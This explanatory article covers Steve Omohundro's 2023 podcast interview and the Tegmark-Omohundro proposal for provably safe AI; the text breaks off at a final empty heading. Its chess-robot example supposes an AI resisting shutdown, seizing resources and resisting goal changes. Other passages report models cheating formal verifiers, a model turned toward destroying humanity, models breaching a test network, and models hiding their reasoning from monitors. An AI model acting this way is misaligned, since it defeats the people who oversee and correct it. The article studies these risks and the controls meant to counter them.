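# Steve Omohundro's 2023 Interview on Provably Safe AGI

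## The interview, its guest and the ideas behind it

*Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* is a podcast interview about how people might keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published it on 6 October 2023. The guest, Steve Omohundro, is a computer scientist who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI since 2007. The occasion was a paper he had posted a month earlier with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and FLI's president. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that powerful machines should run an AI program or carry out a dangerous action only if it comes with a checked mathematical proof of safety.

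Gus Docker, host and director of the Future of Life Institute podcast, interviewed Omohundro for just over two hours. The published record is a list of 21 timestamped chapter titles, with no transcript.

The two men spent the first twelve minutes on provably safe systems in general and the next nine on alignment and evaluations, then turned to proofs about the behaviour of language models and to whether anyone can formalise safety at all. The longest chapter, at nearly thirteen minutes, is about provable contracts, which are secure devices that check a rule before permitting an action. They then discussed digital replicas of real systems, proof-carrying code (software supplied with its own safety proof), and, over several chapters, whether AI can reason logically and write proofs. The last 50 minutes covered the study of neural networks' inner workings, the risk of totalitarianism, tamper-proof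 hardware and limits on what an AI may do or how long it may run. They did not reach the "basic AI drives", the idea that first made Omohundro known in AI safety, until one hour and 42 minutes. Self-improving AI followed, and the closing chapter is about whether AI was overhyped. Feasibility was a recurring subject, as four of the 21 chapter titles are questions that begin with "Can".

### From chess robots to mathematical limits

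Omohundro's ideas about proofs grew out of his earlier work on the drives. He earned degrees in physics and mathematics at Stanford and a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, then became a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois. He designed the programming languages StarLisp and Sather, wrote the 3D graphics for the mathematics program Mathematica, and built systems that learned to read lips and control robots. As early as 1977, he studied with John McCarthy, the creator of the programming language Lisp, and did many projects on proving properties of programs.

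*The Basic AI Drives* appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. In it, Omohundro (2007) argued that giving a machine a harmless goal does not make the machine harmless. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He started from the economist's model of a rational agent, which has a utility function U that gives every possible outcome a number. The agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) is the probability of o given a.

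His standard example is a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. Roboticists often tell nervous onlookers who ask about safety that they can always unplug the machine, but an unplugged robot wins no games, as Omohundro (2013) pointed out in *Rational agents have universal drives*. To use invented numbers, suppose the robot can expect 1,000 more wins if it stays on, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off. That risk lowers its expected total by 100 wins, so any countermeasure that removes the risk and loses fewer than 100 wins scores better than doing nothing. The utility function has no term for the roboticist's life, so it does not rule out a violent countermeasure.

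The other drives follow from the same calculation. More computing power, or money for chess tutors, would help the robot win more games, so it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would resist having checkers added to its goal, because it would then play less chess. Copying itself and improving its search algorithms would also help it win. Omohundro grouped these drives under self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

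How much this predicts about a real AI system depends on how closely the system resembles the economist's agent. Omohundro gave reasons to expect a resemblance but had no experiments to support them. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), he argued that military and economic pressures would lead designers to build approximately rational systems. He also expected self-improving systems to become steadily more rational, because they could improve themselves by removing each irrationality. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, which has no use for self-protection, and a very poor system, which might accept payment to change its goals.

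The argument met a good deal of hostility. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that audience members stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. Others told him that he was treating machines as people, or that the drives arise only in creatures that evolved. He replied that the logic fits anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees and bacteria. That is a fair answer to the point about evolution, but it does little to persuade someone who doubts that a particular AI system pursues one fixed goal. In Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blogger at Utrecht University took Omohundro's paper to be about the kinds of AI that already exist, and to claim that for them the goal will always justify the means. Omohundro's claim was narrower, since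 he wrote only about "sufficiently advanced" systems that nobody has designed to counteract the drives.

Omohundro supported giving AI systems better goals as one safeguard. He also wanted laws and enforcement for machines, modeled on those that usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. But, as he wrote on his website, people can choose a system's goals independently of its intelligence. Some may choose badly or with malice, so he looked for limits that hold whatever a system's goals are. He argued that the laws of mathematics, physics and cryptography constrain even a superintelligence.

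A 2014 blog post gives the reasoning behind Omohundro's claim. The physicist Seth Lloyd had calculated that the visible universe can have performed about 10^122 operations since the big bang. A 500-bit secret key has 2^500 possible values, roughly 3 × 10^150. If the whole universe had been one computer testing a key with every operation, it would by now have tested about one key in 3 × 10^28. Greater intelligence would not change this limit on guessing, but a mathematical shortcut through the cipher would get around it. Omohundro confined his claim to ciphers that can be attacked only by brute force.

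Proof was the more general tool, and in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) called it the best technique then available for guaranteeing that a system is safe. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) described a "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy", in which developers would build more powerful systems in stages, with provable confidence of safety at each stage. The early systems would run only on specified hardware, stay within their allocated resources, make no copies of themselves and not improve themselves uncontrollably. Most of these rules directly block one of the drives, and all of them are far easier to state exactly than a rule such as "do no harm". He conceded that systems which engage with the wider world would be harder to specify, and left them for later.

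### Proofs and tests

"Proof" here has its strict mathematical sense. A *formal specification* states in precise mathematical language what a system must or must not do. For example, the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers needs two clauses. The output b₁, b₂, …, bₙ must satisfy b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, and it must contain exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. The second clause is easy to forget, but without it, a program that returns a row of zeros for every list would meet the specification.

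*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a model of the system meets its specification in every case. For example, a sorting program might build its output one number at a time, placing each new number just before the first larger one already there, or at the end if none is larger. An empty output is trivially in order. If the output is in order before a step, it is still in order afterwards, because everything to the left of the new number is no larger and everything to the right is larger. Each step adds one number from the input and discards nothing. For a list of n numbers, the program therefore stops after n steps with an output that is in order and contains exactly the numbers in the input, which satisfies both clauses of the specification. The proof doesn't depend on the list's length or contents, so it covers every possible list.

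Testing checks one case at a time. Twenty different numbers can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. A machine running a billion tests a second would need 77 years to try them all, and longer lists would still be untested. Testers therefore take a sample and hope that the untested cases resemble the tested ones. In support of his own approach, Omohundro gave the example of Intel, which wrote off $475 million because of a division error that testing had missed in its Pentium chip, and then began to verify its hardware by formal methods.

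Proofs about real software are long and slow for people to write. A *theorem prover* is a program, now often an AI model, that searches for proofs. A *proof checker* is a small program that confirms whether each step is valid. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but Tegmark and Omohundro cited a checker for Metamath, a library of machine-checked mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An engineer can therefore accept a proof from a prover that nobody trusts or understands, as long as the checker and the specification are sound. In 2023 the search still needed human help. Users of Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, had to supply hints in complex cases. For the sorting program, a typical hint would be that the output is in order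 after every step.

Logic limits what can be proved. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent logical system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that some properties of some programs are also beyond proof. Omohundro answered in 2015 that engineers have no use for such contrived cases. Any decent programmer has an argument for why a program will work, and if the argument is correct, a computer can check it. This is convincing for a sorting program that a person wrote, but less so for a neural network that has learned to sort from examples, since nobody had an argument in mind when the network took shape. The research problems at the end of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper include a version of this case: training a network on unsorted lists paired with sorted ones, then using software to recover the algorithm it has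 learned.

The other qualification is that the sorting proof relies on a model in which the computer compares two numbers correctly, and a faulty chip may not. Tegmark and Omohundro counted this among their open problems too, because any description of a physical device as a computation is an approximation, and researchers still had to work out how large its errors can be and what they mean for the device's behaviour.

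### Why alignment training and evaluations seemed too little

AI companies in 2023 relied mainly on two other safeguards, alignment training and evaluations. Alignment training adjusts a neural network so that its behaviour better fits human preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers build a model of which outputs people prefer and use it to tune the network. Evaluations test for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro thought alignment training was valuable and said that passing evaluations was necessary for safety, but they considered neither sufficient. In his MIT talk *Provably Safe AGI* on 7 May 2023, Omohundro (2023) had described current alignment methods as very important but too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees.

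Their reason was that some people will deliberately attack a model. Suppose evaluators try 10,000 prompts, chosen at random from a large pool, and see no harmful answer. By a standard rule of statistics, they can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails on fewer than about three in every 10,000 prompts from that pool. This may be reassuring for ordinary use, but an attacker can go outside the pool and needs to succeed only once. Even random attempts can work. If one prompt in a million gets through, a million random attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. In support, Tegmark and Omohundro cited a theoretical paper on the limits of alignment in language models, which concludes that training that weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it leaves a model open to adversarial prompts.

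Attackers who can get a copy of a model don't need to rely on prompts. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, someone leaked its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, within a week. An anonymous hacker soon turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT", with the goal of destroying humanity. However careful the leading laboratories are, they can't control copies that other people run on their own hardware. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk that December, Tegmark (2023) concluded that trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary, and that the harm has to be physically impossible.

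Omohundro's worry predated all these incidents and did not depend on an attacker. In 2015 he wrote that an AI that learned human morality through reinforcement learning might be safe, but that he could not see how anyone would become sure enough of this to deploy it responsibly. The 2023 paper makes the same distinction between a world where AGI happens to be safe and one where people have very good grounds for believing that it is.

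The claim that testing cannot guarantee safety is hard to dispute, because a finite set of tests cannot exclude a failure that nobody has looked for. Proof can do better only if there is something exact to prove. Correct sorting can be specified in two short clauses. Tegmark and Omohundro had no such specification for "don't drive humanity extinct", and they suggested starting with requirements that people can already write down, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer.

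## How provable safety is meant to work

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal begins with software and extends to physical devices that operate only when given a proof. The software part depends on *proof-carrying code*, programs that can produce, on demand, a machine-checkable proof that running them meets a given specification. The computer scientist George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis for modest guarantees such as type safety, which rules out errors like adding a number to text. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend it to any requirement that people can state exactly, because AI might now find proofs that are too complex for a person to write.

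### The four steps

Making such a program requires discovering the algorithm and knowledge that the task needs, writing the specification, generating code that meets it, and generating a proof that the code does so. People traditionally did all four. For tasks such as translation and image generation, machine learning already discovers the algorithm and knowledge better than any programmer, but it leaves them in a network's weights, where nobody can read them. Under the paper's proposal, people remain responsible for the specification, with AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing, and AI generates the code and the proof. AI may write any software except the proof checker.

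Tegmark and Omohundro would hand so much of the work to AI because people take too long to do it by hand. The paper's example of human verification is seL4, a microkernel, or small operating-system core. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and the group verified 7,500 of them. The proof runs to 200,000 lines, about 27 for every verified line. The project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. The group finished the proof in 2009 and, according to Trustworthy Systems' *L4.Verified*, has since extended it to security properties and to the binary code that the processor runs. At the original rate of 300 verified lines per person-year, a system of a million lines would take more than 3,000 person-years. Better tools would shorten that, but Tegmark and Omohundro wanted verified infrastructure quickly and on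 a large scale, and they thought only AI could supply it.

### Accepting a proof from an untrusted AI

This plan gives the two hardest steps to an AI that nobody has reason to trust. In his December 2023 talk, Tegmark compared a valid proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. If the AI supplies a bad proof, the 300-line checker rejects it and only time is lost. Checking doesn't have to slow the program down, because an operating system can record which programs it has already checked.

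A prover has far fewer candidates to search if it can split the proof in two. Suppose a proof is a string of 2n symbols, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2n) possible strings. If the prover can first identify a halfway statement, it can search for a proof of length n that leads to that statement and another of length n that continues from it, which makes 2^n + 2^n candidates. For n = 10, splitting the proof reduces the search from 1,048,576 strings to 2,048, which is 512 times fewer.

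The saving depends on choosing a good halfway statement. A prover that tried 512 of them before finding a useful one, testing 2,048 candidates each time, would test 1,048,576 in total, as many as without the split. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to choose well, as programmers do when they split a large program into functions. Real provers don't try strings blindly, so the figures illustrate how the problem grows, not how long a proof takes.

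### Getting a program out of a network

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the powerful systems that people finally deploy would generally not be neural networks, a part of the plan they described as controversial. They thought the inner workings of language models were "far too messy" for easy verification. They also thought that networks succeed because of how they learn. A small change to a network's weights produces a small change in its output, so a training program can calculate which changes will reduce the error. This method doesn't work on an ordinary program, because changing one character usually breaks it. Once training is over, the network no longer needs this advantage, and ordinary software could in principle run the same algorithm just as fast.

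Their evidence on speed was weak. They cited a finding that networks do worse than older methods at low-dimensional interpolation (estimating values between known data points), which is a very different task from rewriting a chatbot as readable code. Tegmark suggested in his talk that most of a large language model's parameters store facts, so people might move the facts into a database and prove things only about the small part that holds algorithms.

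A network's knowledge can be turned into a program in two ways. The simpler is for the model to write the code itself, and eventually the proof too, much as a physicist can write down a law of motion without knowing how her own brain works. Tegmark and Omohundro warned that a model might have to reach AGI before it could put all its knowledge into code, and by then it could be too late. In a later talk, Tegmark conjectured that the share of its knowledge a network can export grows with its intelligence. If so, this method works best with the most intelligent systems, which are also the ones people most need to control.

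In 2025, language models could already write small programs and prove them correct quite well. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Tegmark, contains 12,504 formal specifications, most of which call for a single function. The researchers gave ordinary language models a specification and usually five attempts to write both the program and its proof, with the checker's error messages after each failure. The success rate was 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean, where the prover must spell out more of the steps.

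Tegmark also reported a 96 per cent success rate on an easier task, in which the program is already written and the AI restores missing hints for the verifier. That figure counts a program as solved if any of several models solved it. The best single model reached about 89 per cent, according to the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

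Some models in the experiment tried to cheat, so Bursuc and colleagues screened every answer for known tricks, such as a Lean command that makes the software accept a step without proof. They also inspected a sample by hand and found a few specifications with trivial solutions, either because an AI had translated them badly or because the people who wrote them had left something out. A checker will pass a useless program that meets a faulty specification, just as it would pass the sorting program that returns only zeros.

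The second route uses *mechanistic interpretability*, which means studying a trained network's internal parts to work out the algorithms it has learned. Tegmark's example was a network that had learned to add binary numbers. Software extracted a Python program from the network, and his team used Dafny to prove that the program adds correctly. He promised a benchmark covering many more tasks. Two months later, *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) presented that benchmark and a method called MIPS.

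MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a list one position at a time and keep their memory in a few numbers called the hidden state. It searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies the weights in ways meant to preserve the network's behaviour. Next it groups the hidden states into clusters and tries to represent each cluster as a set of bits or whole numbers. This turns the network into a table of which state follows which, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

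For addition, the hidden states fell into four clusters, the number that two bits would produce. One bit was the digit to write down and the other was the carry. At each position, the extracted program looks at the two input digits and the old carry. It writes 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. To add 011 and 001 (3 and 1), the program starts at the right, where 1 and 1 give 0 and carry 1. In the middle, 1 and 0 with the carry again give 0 and carry 1. On the left, 0 and 0 with the carry give 1, so the answer is 100, or 4. The network learned this method, which engineers call a ripple-carry adder, from examples alone.

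The benchmark has 62 tasks, each of which turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into a new list. Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that a network had learned with perfect accuracy, because they were testing program extraction rather than learning. MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw example lists and had three attempts, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. MIPS recovered binary addition but failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7 and on finding the largest number so far. Some failures occurred because noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and others because the network had stored information as a continuous quantity that does not fall into clusters.

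To prove the addition program correct, the team converted it to Dafny and wrote the annotations by hand. The published proof covers only ten-digit binary numbers, although Tegmark said that the result covers "any numbers whatsoever". There are 1,048,576 pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, so a computer could have tested every pair in about a second. The example does show that it is possible to get from a network to a proof. However, the networks in the benchmark were tiny, with at most 81 numbers in the hidden state, and the team did not try the method on a language model.

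### Chips, contracts and keys

A safety proof does not help if an attacker can run a different program. The next layer is therefore *provably compliant hardware*, a physical device proved to meet a specification. The paper's examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings and a graphics chip, or GPU, that runs only proof-carrying code. Software on such a chip could no more break the rules than it could break the laws of physics. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to protect nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, and then the GPUs that run AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

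The chips would lock out every unproved program, even one that is safe. The paper justifies this with Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem), which says that any statement true in all models has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it. But a chip can detect only whether someone has supplied a proof, not whether one exists, so a safe program whose shortest proof is too long to find would stay locked out. Training would also need a separate specification, because a new network has to run before anyone can extract a program from it. That specification could perhaps require confining the network instead of proving what it will do.

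A *provable contract* applies the same principle to actions, so that a device can act only if secure hardware finds that the action complies with a formal rule. The idea generalises the smart contract, a blockchain program that makes a payment when set conditions hold. A provable contract might control a drone or a chemical plant and check evidence such as a digital signature or a safety proof. It is supposed to make a breach physically impossible, rather than deter one through fear of a court as an ordinary contract does. A *provable meta-contract* governs how people create and change the other contracts. It might set a voting procedure for amendments or require every contract to obey local law.

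All of this fails if someone can open the device and rewire it. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed fitting it with sensors for temperature, pressure, radiation, acceleration and electric and magnetic fields, and erasing its cryptographic keys if the sensors detect tampering. The device could then no longer decrypt its secrets or prove its identity to the rest of the network. However, an attacker who only wants to disable the device can trigger the erasure on purpose. The sensors also don't protect against a flaw that someone has built in at the factory. The paper cites a chip attack in which a rare instruction slowly charges a hidden capacitor until it opens a back door, so the manufacturing would need protection too.

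Secure chips would make several simpler controls possible:

- **Mortal AI** has an expiry date, and the chip's own clock enforces it.
- **Throttled AI** runs on chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would share them out among its machines. Tegmark and Omohundro credited the idea to the physicist Anthony Aguirre.
- **Geofenced AI** runs only where a satellite-positioning module in the hardware confirms that it may.
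- **Least privilege** means that a program can reach only the information and resources it needs for its legitimate purpose. The paper leaves open whether anyone can turn this into a formal specification.

Docker and Omohundro discussed tamper-proof hardware, mortal and throttled AI, and least privilege, according to the Future of Life Institute's chapter list. These controls address the problem of the chess robot that will not let anyone unplug it. If the tokens it needs to run expire after an hour, the robot stops within an hour of the regulator halting the supply, whatever its goal is. If tokens did not expire, a robot with a drive to acquire resources would have reason to hoard them. Even with expiry, it would have reason to steal or forge them, so the issuer needs at least as much protection as the chips. In an online comment, Omohundro wrote that provable protections for hardware would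 also allow hard limits on AI systems' computing power and ability to copy themselves.

### A virus attack, stage by stage

Tegmark and Omohundro used a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, to show how the parts work together. A terrorist group uses AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, spreads it over a city with drones and sends out propaganda through automated accounts. The paper places a check at every stage, and each check needs a definition written in advance.

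| Stage | What the system checks | What people must already have specified |
|---|---|---|
| An AI designs the virus | A proof that the design is safe for humans | Which biological designs harm people |
| A data centre runs the AI | A certificate that the program is safe | What such a program may and may not do |
| A factory sells the GPUs | Provable safety checks on the sale | Which chips and buyers qualify |
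| A machine synthesises the DNA | A proof that the job is safe | Which sequences are dangerous, alone or in combination |
| Drones release the virus | A proof that the flight is safe | Where a drone may fly and what it may carry |
| Accounts spread the message | Proof that a human is behind each one | What counts as evidence of being human |

Some of these definitions are much harder to write than others. A list of permitted flight zones is relatively simple, but critics doubt that anyone can define a harmful virus mathematically. The synthesiser could instead require a signature from a licensed laboratory, which is easy to specify, but safety would then depend on the signer's judgement.

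Layered checks help because attackers have to get past all of them. If the design software and the synthesiser each miss one dangerous design in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 10,000 gets past both. If both rely on the same definition of a dangerous sequence, a virus that gets past one will get past the other, so the second check adds almost no protection.

### Who would write the rules

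The paper compares its system to drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a medicine. Society would agree on safety standards for AI, the law would require makers of powerful hardware to build them in, and enforcement would then be automatic. Tegmark argued in his 2023 talk that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

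In his later essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro rejected the common proposal to keep "humans in the loop" by having a person approve what an AI does. He argued that people think too slowly for that, and that anyone with the power to approve becomes a target for bribery, blackmail or manipulation. He proposed "Humans-Define-the-Loop" instead, in which people settle the rules in advance and machines apply them. He wanted the rules written in a general mathematical language such as Lean or Metamath, and expected AI to help translate existing manuals and textbooks into it.

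Translating safety rules into formal logic makes the specification harder for people to control. Omohundro said a formal text is four to ten times as long as the informal original, so a 100-page laboratory safety manual would become 400 to 1,000 pages of logic. If an AI drafts those pages, people keep control only if they can tell whether the formal version still means what the manual meant.

Docker and Omohundro also discussed the risks of totalitarianism for about two and a half minutes. People can break an unjust law, and officials can decline to enforce it, but neither would be possible with a rule built into every powerful chip. Whoever issues the tokens for throttled AI could shut down every system that depends on them, including a political opponent's.

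Tegmark and Omohundro's safeguard is the meta-contract, which could require a vote before anyone changes the rules. It could guarantee that votes are counted by the agreed procedure, but people would still have to agree on who votes and who writes the first version. Tegmark and Omohundro list provable governance among the paper's unsolved problems, and warn that no technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government.

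## What Omohundro expected, and what has happened since

Omohundro made few dated predictions. Most of the dates in his 2023 writing are median forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, and he cited them to show how little time there might be. His own expectations were about what AI would soon be able to prove, attack and explain, and what people would then build with it. The Future of Life Institute's chapter list for the Docker interview gives no dates or odds, but his papers, posts and other interviews are specific enough to compare with events.

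### The dates for AGI

In May 2023 Omohundro cited Metaculus estimates of 2026 for "weak AGI", 2031 for "AGI with robots", and superintelligence six months after AGI. By September both AGI medians were a year later. Tegmark and Omohundro gave 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition of AGI, and expected superintelligence within "a few years" after that.

The two dates are forecasts for different questions. The weak version requires a single system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explained in 2023. The tests include solving the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A bundle of specialised programs does not count, and the system must be able to explain how it works.

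The other question is much harder. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces some of its rules. A system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio, and try to expose the machine with difficult questions. It must average at least 90 per cent on a set of questions from many fields of expertise. With suitable robotic hardware, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions. A system could surpass every human at intellectual work and still fail the assembly task.

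The six-month gap before superintelligence is harder to interpret because Omohundro's May post does not specify which kind of AGI it starts from. The Metaculus question cited in the September paper measures the gap from weak AGI. Combined with the May figures, that would put superintelligence in 2026 or 2027, several years before the median date for a system that can also build the model car.

Forecasters have kept changing their minds. The February and March 2026 figures below come from copies of the question on Longterm Wiki, and the June and July figures come directly from Metaculus.

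| Date of estimate | Median for weak AGI | Median for general AI with robotics |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 2026 | 2031 |
| September 2023 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both questions were still open in late July 2026. The May 2023 estimate for weak AGI had not come true by then, and the September estimate of 2027 still matched the current median. The robotics estimate is not due for years. A median is only the date by which forecasters think the chance reaches 50%, so missing it narrowly is not a serious failure. The larger problem is that the medians move so much. The median for general AI shifted earlier by more than two years between February and July 2026, which makes it weak evidence for any particular year.

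Omohundro wrote in *Regulating AGI* that AGI is "likely to be developed by 2030". He pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all expected to reach it by then, and thought their spending, such as $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, made this more credible. The spending is good evidence that the companies and their backers believe the forecast, but they could all be wrong.

*Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, an August 2024 summary of Omohundro's discussions with Ben Goldhaber, argues that people should start preparing immediately if there is even a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030. "Transformative" here means a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In the comments, Omohundro wrote that, considering only technical factors, human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and superhuman AI a year or two later. He added that a war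 in which armies attacked data centres and chip factories could slow this progress.

One of his warnings is too vague to judge right or wrong. In StarTalk's *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, an interview about his 2024 Future of Life Award, he said that AI systems able to act on the basic drives would probably arrive within a year or two. He gave no test for telling a drive towards self-protection, for example, from an ordinary fault that keeps a program running.

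### Proving theorems and proving programs

The 2023 paper is much more definite about proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI did not yet have all the abilities their plan required, "but trends suggest that it soon will". They suspected that machine learning was about to revolutionize automated theorem proving, as it had other fields from around 2014. They told anyone who expected this to take decades that most AI researchers had recently said the same about abilities GPT-4 already had.

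Their evidence was two results on the Metamath library. OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5 per cent of a set of its theorems in 2020, and Meta's HyperTree Proof Search proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. The systems had not seen the proofs of these test theorems, but people had already proved them all, so the scores measured how well AI could rediscover known mathematics.

Later forecasts were easier to check. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in August 2024 that many researchers in the area thought AI was "about two years" from proving theorems as well as a human PhD. Omohundro said on StarTalk that he hoped for superhuman AI mathematicians within two or three years.

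By late 2026 AI was proving theorems that nobody had proved before. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The determinant and the permanent are both numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs show that the permanent, unlike the determinant, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Both proofs have machine-checkable versions in Lean.

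Nine days later, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

Omohundro's forecast about theorem proving came true roughly on time. These results also support the part of the plan that relies on untrusted provers.

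Verified software has advanced less. In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark reported that the success rate for proving existing programs correct had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. Writing both the program and its proof remained harder, as Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark had shown.

Most of the tasks in that benchmark were single functions. In a system with 1,000 functions of similar difficulty, AI would leave 180 unproved at the 82 per cent success rate for Dafny, and 560 at the 44 per cent rate for Verus. An attacker may need only one unproved function. The remaining functions are also likely to be the hard ones, so the last few per cent could take most of the work. Somebody would then have to prove that the functions behave properly together. Unlike a mathematical conjecture, code can also change after it has been proved, so the proofs would need repair whenever an update changed it.

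Omohundro acknowledged part of this gap in *Regulating AGI*. Discussing VERINA, a project that studies how well language models generate verified code, he wrote that performance was not yet high enough to affect the software industry, though it was improving rapidly. In November 2025, Tegmark's group was working on a larger demonstration, a formal verification of the messaging app Signal, which he said would be the first of its kind.

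Goldhaber and Omohundro had made a more demanding forecast about a system for safely controlling an industrial process, which might take a software team a year. They wrote that in two years, by August 2026, an AI tool "may be able" to generate a formally verified version from the system's requirements in an afternoon. Benchmark scores for single functions don't establish that AI can do this, and the forecast allowed that it might not happen. Their broader expectation that AI would soon automate program verification has partly come true, since AI can now do much of the work of verifying small programs with good specifications.

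### Hacking

Tegmark and Omohundro expected every AGI to be able to "hack systems and break codes" as skillfully as the best human hackers of 2023. They gave no date for this prediction, which was their reason for thinking that ordinary security would fail.

In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro's example of the state of the art was CyberGym, a project in which AI agents had found 15 previously unknown flaws in then-current versions of large software projects. The results from 2026 are much stronger. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network that it had hardened and left without a planted way in. Both models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol,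 had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

The conditions favoured the attacking models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. The result also does not show how the models rank against the best human hackers, which is the forecast's comparison. On codebreaking, Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

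The number of known software flaws has risen too. By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) on the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The count reflects how many flaws people and their tools find, and most of the finders may be trying to fix them. VulnCheck says the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, but at that rate the number of exploited flaws would have risen from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

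The hacking forecast has partly come true. The claim about every AGI remains untested, and so does whether the models would do as well against a network defended by skilled people.

### Turning networks into code

Tegmark and Omohundro thought mechanistic interpretability was advancing remarkably fast. They wrote that in a year it had made more fundamental progress than all of traditional neuroscience, though there is no way to measure this. Most of the work still depended on people using hand-crafted techniques, and the two men wanted AI to take it over. Once powerful AI systems were doing it, "we may see yet another ML-powered revolution", after which tools might convert what a network had learned into verified code.

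That has not been borne out for language models. Michaud and colleagues extracted programs from 32 very small networks in 2024, and by then the people behind the proposal were starting to rely less on interpretability. None of the 14 projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro recommended that August is about extracting algorithms from networks. When a commenter objected that provable bounds on a large network's behaviour would be too wide to be useful, Omohundro agreed that trying to bound systems like transformers, the networks behind today's language models, might not be fruitful. He would instead require the AI to write a separate program, with a proof that the program is safe. He wrote that an AI that can't do this "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

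Tegmark took the same approach in his 2025 talk. It doesn't require understanding the network, but the model might have to reach AGI first. The 2023 paper had already described this risk.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading it. Reading that reasoning would matter much less if anyone could turn such a model into readable, verified code.

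### Building the infrastructure

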